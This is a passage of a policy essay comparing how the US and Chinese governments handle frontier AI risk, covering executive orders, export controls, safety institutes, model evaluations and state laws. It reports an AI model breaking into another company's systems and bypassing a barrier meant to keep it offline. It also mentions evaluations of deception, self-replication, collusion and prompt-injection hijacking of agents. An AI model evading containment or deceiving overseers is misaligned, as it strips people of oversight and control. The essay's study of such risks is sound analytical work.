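| Dangers that define them | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Report plans, security measures and test results | Give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it |
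| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who runs it | Commerce Department | The National Security Agency decides which models qualify |

Trump's version provides for officials to examine the model itself and not just the company's account of it, which goes further, but it is weaker in most other respects. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access. The final text also rules out using its section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers can decline to take part, and that the Treasury had not requested money for the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order directed it to lead.

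Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called parts of the order "a rehash" of Biden's proposals, Eastern Mirror reported. But the White House still called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Ten days after Trump's government ruled out licensing under his order, it used export controls to impose a license requirement. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and access their hacking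 abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The legal basis was new. Commerce had long advised that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would benefit, but the provision on that risk names particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Outsiders therefore knew about it mainly through Anthropic.

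On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls for Mythos. The same day, Mayer Brown reports, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group first, at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

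The government took an American company's best product off the market for almost three weeks during a race it had promised to win. A government that put development before everything else would not have done that. The decision shows that officials feared what the models could do in the wrong hands, but it does not show that they feared loss of control, because the letter was about foreign spies, not about models disobeying Anthropic.

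### Rejecting control in public

Trump became more dismissive in public that autumn. On September 22, 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, quotes him comparing people who fear that "AI is going to kill us all" to people who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. A UN scientific panel had just issued a brief on loss of human control, prompted by an OpenAI model breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three years earlier, Biden had told the same assembly that people must govern AI, not be governed by it.

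In the speech, Trump rejected international control of AI and conceded that every major technology "brings challenges". A leader could object to UN oversight and still worry about AI. But Trump also ridiculed the people who give the warnings, which went well beyond arguing about who should make the rules.

Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!", as Roytburg reports. The post matches a section of his June order that directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter a criminal who uses a model for theft, but it is poor protection against a model that breaks into a company during a test, as in the Hugging Face case, because computer-crime law generally requires human intent. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for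 the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump had told the UN "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes in a poll of his social media followers favored the new name over "superior intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same, though Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress.

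The new name will make American statements harder to interpret. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for the possible future systems they most fear losing control of. In federal documents, the term now covers everything the law defines as AI, including programs that recommend films. If an American official promises to keep "super intelligence" safe, foreigners will find the term as ambiguous as English readers find *anquan*.

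On the same day, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, together with the president of OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety. They agreed that developers should track dangerous abilities, check whether models are aligned with safety requirements, hire outside auditors and form independent board oversight committees. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies already followed several of these practices. She also notes that OpenAI had disclosed in August that the model in the Hugging Face breach bypassed a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. The accord thus brought alignment back into a White House-sponsored document a few weeks after the breach had shown why it mattered. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering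 whether to give the accord legal force.

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" alongside three other officials. The force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*) and consult companies, consumers and religious organizations (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

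### Why did Washington turn?

Biden's officials seem to have believed their warnings. The best evidence against this is how little they asked of American companies. They required reports when they could have tried to require safe results, and they set the threshold above the models of the day. They also signed the order two days before a summit of foreign governments. But much of their later work, such as surveying companies and drafting a rule on quarterly reports, had no foreign audience to impress. In the administration's last days, when he had little left to gain from posturing, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the news site Axios that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether America or China prevailed.

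The facts better support the view that the officials were sincere but that only their own party shared their concern. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day. However, the parties were less neatly divided on the danger itself. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Republicans had campaigned against Biden's order as a whole, which also dealt with civil rights, workers and discrimination. The order listed loss of control as one item in a definition, which was repealed along with everything else.

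Another explanation, the leadership reading, is that Biden used the warnings to organize other countries around American rules, and that Trump had no use for them. This is partly true. Biden's order has a section on American leadership abroad, and in March 2024 his diplomats led a UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. But that resolution, like most of China's diplomatic texts, had little to do with loss of control, and Biden's most explicit warning appeared in a domestic order. Trump also kept the goal of leading other countries. One of the three pillars of his Action Plan is international diplomacy, pursued by exporting American chips, models and software. He kept this goal after dropping the warnings, which suggests that he, at least, did not think they were needed to achieve it.

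Finally, the US government may have stayed concerned about loss of control but used other terms for it. The Action Plan's research on control, CAISI's testing, the June order and the accord all support this reading. In a national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Trump also asked for military and intelligence AI to be "steerable, and controllable". The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists his other AI measures, including the Action Plan, under the heading "Driving American AI Dominance", so officials apparently saw no conflict between control and dominance.

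But the concerns that survived were mostly about security. The Congressional Research Service describes an "apparent shift in focus" from safety, in the sense of aligning AI with human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. "Controllable" may mean only that a commander can rely on the tool, much as China's *kekong* (可控) can mean that the state is in charge of the technology. The clearest exceptions are the 2025 research program and the alignment checks in the 2026 accord, and neither requires companies to do anything.

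This evidence favors a mix of explanations. Biden's officials were probably sincere, their successors cared much less about loss of control, and agencies that deal with hackers and spies kept the part of the old policy they would have wanted anyway. The development-first reading partly fits both governments, since Biden never asked a company to slow down and Trump did so only when he saw a threat to national security.

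### Sincere officials, an unreliable state

Biden's officials could mean every word of the order and still be unable to promise that the United States would stick to it. They could be sincere without being credible to another government, because credibility depends on how likely the United States is to keep doing what they said after they leave office.

A president can sincerely believe in a danger and still respond with an order that is unlikely to last, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that each presidential election has a 50% chance of bringing in the other party, and that a new president from the other party has an 80% chance of revoking an order like Biden's. The order then has a 60% chance of surviving each election, and about a 22% chance of surviving the three elections in the ten years after its signing. These odds don't depend on whether Biden believed in the danger.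 If Congress had passed the same duty as a law with a 90% chance of surviving each election, it would have had about a 73% chance of lasting the decade.

Beijing could therefore have believed Biden completely in 2023 and still have been right not to base its own policy on American restraint. China doesn't have this problem, since Xi faces no election and the Party can keep to a policy for decades. But China also has no opposition or independent court to hold the Party to a policy, and in 2023 the government softened its draft rules for chatbots after only three months.

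American dismissals of the risk have also been an unreliable guide for other governments. In June 2026 Trump ruled out licensing under his order, and ten days later his commerce secretary required Anthropic to obtain a license. In a September speech at the UN, Trump ridiculed fears of AI, and a week later he was promoting an accord under which companies would check their models' alignment. Chinese officials who took the UN speech as a forecast of American policy would have made the same mistake as those who relied on Biden's order.

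## What do the two AI safety institutes show?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests the risks of advanced AI. To keep one running, a government must pay for salaries and computers every year. Quek calls these installment costs, and they make an institute potentially better evidence of concern than a speech. The United States announced its institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and China launched CnAISDA, its self-described counterpart, in February 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also dates from Bletchley, is a useful comparison because Britain pays for serious testing even though American and Chinese companies build most of the models.

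| | US center (late 2026) | CnAISDA (2025) | British institute (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | No budget of its own | £66 million a year |
| Staff | Small, with an acting director | None of its own | More than 100 technical staff |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department office, set up without an act of Congress | Coalition of existing bodies; exact tie to the state unclear | Part of the science ministry, set up without an act of Parliament |
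| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Not set up to test models | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to delay a release | None | None | None |

The three bodies differ most in money. They differ least in power, since none of them can stop a company from releasing a model.

### Three names in three years

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement and voluntary standards. She did this by administrative decision, so the next secretary could change its mission the same way. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. By late October 2026, after Trump's order on the term "super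 intelligence", it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center's access to models, which depends on the companies' consent, has nevertheless grown under Trump. The Biden-era institute had agreements with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that it renegotiated the two older agreements to match Trump's policies. The new agreements allow testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

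Its budget has not grown to match. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Congress also set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, so the safety budget has been small under both Biden and Trump. Another office in the same department has agreed to award $500 million to one technology company, SandboxAQ, according to NIST, enough to fund the center for fifty years. Industrial subsidies generally cost more than testing, so this comparison overstates the gap in priorities, but the British budget shows that a government can find uses for much more than $10 million.

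The center has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman was still acting head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by then the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

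The Trump administration could have closed the center in 2025 but kept it, which is some evidence that officials wanted AI tested. But they may have had other reasons to keep it. NIST describes the center as the industry's "primary point of contact" with the government on testing, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies may prefer one technical office that works by agreement over several agencies with legal powers. Trump's officials also wanted to know which models could help hackers, and the center already employed people who could measure that.

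When the US government acted forcefully in 2026, it mostly worked through offices other than its AI safety institute. Trump's June order left the key decisions to the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

Outsiders have also found it harder to see what American testers are doing. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House finished its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models in August 2026 but showed it only to companies that might take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that it was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to the models. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy makes sense, but Chinese officials can't treat American testing as a sign of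 restraint if they don't know what the tests are or whether anyone has failed one.

### Does the American center test for loss of control?

The center's mandate does not name loss of control among the dangers it lists. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for other risks, and after the break-ins of summer 2026 it would be hard to deny that runaway agents are a demonstrable risk. The mandate also includes looking for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but the worry there is that a foreign government might secretly direct a model, so somebody would still control it.

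The Biden-era institute did only a little better in its published tests. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart reported that they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get around its safeguards. The AI development tests are relevant to loss of control because a model that can do AI research might speed up progress beyond what people can supervise. But the institutes reported no test of whether the model would deceive or evade its overseers, although Biden's order had named that danger. In 2025 the British institute published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, so a government body could create tests of this kind.

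When given a choice, the American center has repeatedly focused on misuse. In February 2025 it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The resulting benchmark, DualChem, came out twenty months later. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and they measure both how much a model would help a novice and whether it withholds help when it should. Scale tested about thirty frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions accurately, with the best scoring about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was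 high and the benefit low. These results are worrying, but they concern a person with bad intentions using a model that follows instructions. The center has since asked for public comments on a guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user, which also mostly concerns misuse.

Its clearest work on loss of control is advice rather than a test. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise limits its operator set on its task or on human oversight. The definition excludes incidents in which a hacker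 tricked the agent into acting, so it separates loss of control from misuse more clearly than most official texts in either country.

The drafters advise developers to assume that agents will "frequently" find and exploit security gaps. They also recommend that developers restrict any channel through which someone or something could copy a model's weights, prepare ways to shut agents down quickly, run drills, track near misses, and report incidents to the government. This advice resembles the third version of TC260's framework, published a month earlier, and both texts appeared after the same run of alarming incidents.

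This guidance does well on the audience test, since the three agencies wrote it for developers rather than for a summit. Two of the agencies work on cybersecurity, but the guidance also covers incidents unrelated to hacking, such as an agent that moves money or operates machinery without permission. A government interested only in cybersecurity would have had little reason to include those. The guidance is much weaker as a costly signal, because companies are free to ignore it and the center did not promise to test for anything on the list.

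### Chinese models under American test

CAISI has reported on Chinese models several times, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and April 2026. Its most recent detailed report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), examines an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released that June. The testers downloaded the weights, ran the model on their own cloud servers, and compared it with American models. For the capability tests, the American developers supplied non-public versions with some safeguards switched off.

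They found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but only about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it reached 21% of the possible steps, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, the testers treated these results on refusals as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

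One result favored Z.ai. The testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack an agent running on the model, and none of the publicly known attacks worked. Other open-weight models had done worse. In a hijacking, the operator loses control to another person, so it would not count as a control incident under the center's October definition. The assessment has no section on whether the model deceives its overseers, resists shutdown or tries to copy itself. Those questions matter especially for an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall it.

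The tests served both safety and competition. An American company considering GLM-5.2 would want to know about its safeguards, and a propaganda exercise would have left out the good result on hijacking. However, the report opens with how far China lags behind the American frontier and gives Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have no bearing on safety. The center's mandate openly combines the two purposes and includes assessing "the state of international SI competition" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The first DeepSeek evaluation also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Like China's own ideological checks on chatbots, that measurement has nothing to do with whether people can shut a model down.

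The timing of publication also suggests competition. In June 2026 the administration told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out Trump's new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarized. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised the reported halt in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd 2026). Yet on July 17 the center released its report on GLM-5.2 (NIST 2026). If officials stopped reports on American models but allowed one on a Chinese model, the public would learn mainly about the rival's weaknesses. Officials may instead, or also, have had a more innocent motive, since anyone can test an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, while a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a company's secrets or a method of attack.

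### A network at Tsinghua

CnAISDA is a different kind of organization. Singer and colleagues studied it in the months after its launch, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They found a coalition of existing bodies, and its Chinese name uses the word "network" (网络) rather than "association". Its main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI risk and, to a lesser extent, to advise the government. They saw few signs that it would test Chinese models.

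Tsinghua University is CnAISDA's hub, and the institute's listed address and telephone number are there. The other members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is also under the ministry and had done little on AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help or speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

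The network structure solved a domestic problem by letting the government accept most of the groups competing to be China's safety institute without choosing one. After the BAAI conference in June 2024, where Chinese panelists spoke warmly of founding an institute, groups in Beijing and Shanghai had set up rival bodies, and websites had appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. The network also cost very little. Later in 2025 the same researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact status was still unclear.

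All this fits the leadership reading well. CnAISDA debuted before a foreign audience, at a side event of the Paris summit. It has no website in Chinese, so it is plainly not trying to persuade Chinese companies. Approving it required so little of the government that Beijing would have readily done so whether it believed in the risk of loss of control or only wanted to be included in international discussions. Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably supported the network mainly to take part in global discussions, although the experts who built it seem truly worried about catastrophe.

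The founders' choice of topics is harder to explain as salesmanship. By February 2025 governments were losing interest in catastrophic risk. France and India had announced their own institutes the month before without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founding document nevertheless called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". A network designed only to please the governments in Paris would have said more about jobs and access. But the audience also included Western scientists, who would have liked the language.

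Singer and colleagues proposed an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on whether top leaders engaged with frontier risks at the World AI Conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. The outcome was modest. CnAISDA ran well-attended panels on subjects such as how countries might verify each other's AI promises, and reissued company safety pledges, this time without DeepSeek. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in his speech. It is unclear whether CnAISDA has gained money or staff since then. The state has put its most visible institution-building effort into WAICO, which, like CnAISDA, has no power to test models.

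### Red lines in Shanghai

The network's members do carry out tests, and their work is the strongest institutional evidence of concern in China. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that also builds its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable dangers. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. A model that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further until the danger has been dealt with.

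The two organizations then applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models, testing for seven dangers. Three were hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation of people's opinions. The other four are forms of loss of control or steps toward it: AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulating people.

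Chinese researchers had previously done little work on dangers such as strategic deception, according to AI Frontiers. It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who judged that the laboratory's work had come closer to American and British evaluations in subject and method. The Shanghai researchers used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. A Chinese state-backed laboratory has therefore published tests for loss of control that cover subjects the American center's mandate omits. American companies and nonprofits do far more of this work than either institution, and AI Frontiers describes the Chinese field as much less mature.

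Testing is a better sign of sincerity than joining a network because it takes researchers' time and computing power, and because the results may embarrass Chinese companies. A government that wanted only influence abroad might still fund some testing, since published evaluations earn respect from foreign scientists, and the laboratory released this work during a conference with many foreign guests. But the laboratory could have earned that respect without testing for self-replication, since tests on chemistry and hacking have earned it for the American center.

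The work is stronger evidence about the laboratory than about the leaders in Beijing, since ministers do not necessarily choose the research topics of an institution the state funds. Singer and colleagues also warn that the quality of evaluations by CnAISDA's members is sometimes unclear, and that some of these tests look for statements that harm China's image. Most importantly, the red lines are not binding. If a DeepSeek model crossed one, the laboratory could publish the result but would have no authority to block the model's release.

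### A safety partner on the Entity List

The two countries' institutes could learn something about each other's sincerity by working together, but American law makes that harder. In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, the Commerce Department put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founding members, on its Entity List. American organizations need a license to supply technology to anyone on the list, which the government generally uses against organizations it connects to foreign militaries. Commerce also houses the American safety center, CnAISDA's counterpart.

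The listing does not forbid conversation, as AI Frontiers points out, but the boundary is vague for a technical subject like AI. An American scientist could discuss published research with BAAI fairly safely. Sending BAAI unpublished software that tests whether models deceive their overseers might count as a technology transfer, and a cautious university lawyer would probably advise against it. The listing is poor evidence that Washington doesn't care about loss of control, because a government could fear both runaway AI and the Chinese military. In practice, it makes joint testing riskier for the Americans who would do it, even though such testing would show more than another joint statement.

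## Has either government made rules that bind?

Since neither country's safety institute can stop a release, any firm limit on AI developers has to come from law. China has binding rules on AI, most of which cover what chatbots say and how people use AI-generated content. The US federal government has hardly any AI-specific rules. Neither government requires developers to show that they can keep control of a frontier model, though California comes close.

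| Rule | Binding on developers? | Covers loss of control? | Who enforces it? | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | No | CAC and other agencies | Testing, and months of waiting for approval |
| China's labeling rules (2025) | Yes | No | CAC and other agencies | Labeling work |
| China's Cybersecurity Law amendments (2026) | Not in the article on AI | Only as general "risk monitoring" | Mainly the CAC | None known from the AI article |
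| Trump's June order (2026) | No | No | Nobody | None that it requires |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic (2026) | Yes, on one company | No | Commerce Department | Almost three weeks without its best models |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Yes | State attorney general | Reports, and possible fines of up to $1 million per violation |

### What China makes developers do

The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. Before a company can offer the Chinese public a chatbot that might sway opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. These requirements delayed at least one important product, Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu unveiled it in March 2023, when Chinese companies were rushing to compete with ChatGPT, but could not open it to everyone until August 31, when the first approvals came through.

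So Beijing has already held up a product from a company it wanted to succeed, though largely to check it for forbidden content.

The labeling rules, in force since September 2025, require a visible notice on AI-made text, images, sound and video, and a hidden mark in the file's data. They help people recognize fakes but do not address whether an AI system obeys its operators.

The CAC does enforce its rules. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed some 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. The campaign's targets included unregistered services and tools for faking people's faces and voices.

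The rules above support Sheehan and Singer's view that content control takes priority, provided that "content" includes fraud and deepfakes as well as politics. The ethics review rules that the science ministry and other bodies issued in 2023 are a partial exception. They apply to research, which the generative AI measures exempt, and require a second review by outside experts for certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. That description might cover a frontier agent. But the list of projects also includes algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, and no expert review is known to have stopped a frontier model.

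### Laws that name the risk but assign no duty

China's Cybersecurity Law, a national statute that carries penalties, has included an article on AI since its amendments took effect on January 1, 2026. The article commits the state to support research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promote AI's use. It places no requirements on developers.

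The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. A company whose model broke out of a test and crippled a power grid might face that fine, but it would be for failing to secure its network, and the law would treat the model like any other faulty software.

China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, comes closer to the subject. It lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and epidemics, among the events officials should prepare for. In Chinese law, emergency response includes prevention and monitoring, so the plan could in principle justify watching developers before anything goes wrong. The listing is decent evidence of concern, since the plan is written for the Chinese officials who would have to prepare. However, the word for "security" is again *anquan*, so an "AI security incident" could be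 a large data leak as easily as a runaway agent. The plan's instructions are also for governments, and it doesn't require developers to change anything.

China has not passed a general AI law, which could turn all this into legal duties. The State Council put a draft on its legislative agenda in 2023 and again in 2024. In 2025 it dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Groups of Chinese scholars have published their own drafts, one of which would require permits for AI activities on a "negative list" of risky uses. The government has kept to narrower rules, which it can write faster and change more easily than a general law.

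### Four months from a framework to a plan

TC260's safety frameworks aren't binding, but they lead to standards that can be. The committee published version 1.0 of its framework in September 2024. According to Sheehan and Singer, by January 2025 it had drafted an "AI Safety Standards System" that mapped the existing and future standards needed to implement the framework. Some of the standards on labeling were in effect by October 2025.

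Chinese standards are either mandatory or recommended. Companies must follow a mandatory national standard, such as the one that specifies how to label AI content. A recommended standard is officially voluntary, but regulators can make it compulsory in practice by using it to judge applications. They do this with the chatbot testing standard, which covers 31 risks and requires at least 2,000 questions.

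The standard most relevant to frontier risk would grade AI systems by how dangerous they are. TC260 invited organizations to help draft it ten days after releasing version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. The framework grades a system by its level of intelligence, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Grading by intelligence matters for loss of control because a regulator could then set stricter duties for a highly capable agent even if it never said anything offensive. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and it would bind only once the regulators of particular industries adopted it.

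They also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The early record supports them on speed, but it comes from labeling, which was an easy part of the guidance to make binding. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, credited version 2.0 with bringing existential risks, such as AI "evolving uncontrollable behavior", into policy, though discussing such risks in policy falls far short of testing for them.

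### How much does a missing rule prove?

The lack of a safety law is usually weak evidence of insincerity, but it is harder to excuse in China. China's regulator already examines chatbots before launch, so it could add questions about deception or self-copying by revising a standard, without a legislative vote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried government had a 60% chance of making this change by now, and a government that wanted only influence had a 10% chance. The chance of not seeing the change would then be 40% for the worried government and 90% for the other. An observer who started at even odds should now think there is about a 31% chance that the government is worried.

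The weak point in this estimate is the assumed 60% chance that a worried government would have acted by now. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI risks as immature in China and everywhere else, and a careful regulator might not want to base an exam on tests that a model can recognize and cheat on. If the chance were only 30%, the observer's estimate would fall only to 44%. The absence of the rule therefore becomes stronger evidence against real worry as the tests improve.

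The same argument applies to the US government. Biden used the Defense Production Act, without asking Congress, to demand test results from developers. Trump could do the same, but he has chosen not to and has explained why.

### What binds American developers

As of December 2026, no federal statute written for AI requires a company to test a frontier model before release, to report that it is training one, or to tell the government when one escapes its controls. Biden's reporting requirement is no longer in force, and Trump's June 2026 order "doesn't compel AI companies to share information" about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

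Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Heads of government rarely give such direct evidence for the development-first reading. Industry had complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology, and the version he signed was less demanding.

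In the Federal Register text, the order's clause on licensing applies to only one section, so the Commerce Department could still use export law against Anthropic. The department's export-control letter is the clearest case of a federal action burdening a frontier developer, but it was an improvised response to one company's models and created no general duty.

Older laws also bind AI companies. A company that lies to customers about its safety practices risks prosecution for deception, and one that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks to investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in September, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law can thus draw a blunter warning from a developer than any federal AI rule in force,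 but it protects investors and sets no requirements for the model itself.

Antitrust law may even work against caution, since companies risk breaking it if they agree with rivals to hold back a product. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. The administration's term, "moat-digging," implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, since the leaders of any industry would benefit from a legal agreement not to compete. But a government that feared loss of control might have offered to supervise a slowdown itself.

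The federal rules that address AI directly are mostly about content, as in China. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. An order that Trump signed that July tells agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. American companies that refuse to meet the neutrality standard lose only government business, whereas a Chinese company that fails its government's ideological test can't offer its model to the public. Still, both governments found it easier to write rules about a model's output than about keeping the model under human control.

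### California's law, and Washington's campaign against the states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden used, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

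The definitions explicitly include loss of control. One kind of catastrophic risk is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and so contributing to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely. Large developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. China's generative AI measures don't cover such models.

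California's SB 53 requires developers to have a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide most of what the plan contains. The law doesn't let the state block a release, and a $1 million fine is trivial to companies that investors value at a trillion dollars or more. New York and Illinois have since passed laws also built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements its law to matter well beyond the United States.

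None of this is evidence that the federal government is worried. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, using executive powers:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
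- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
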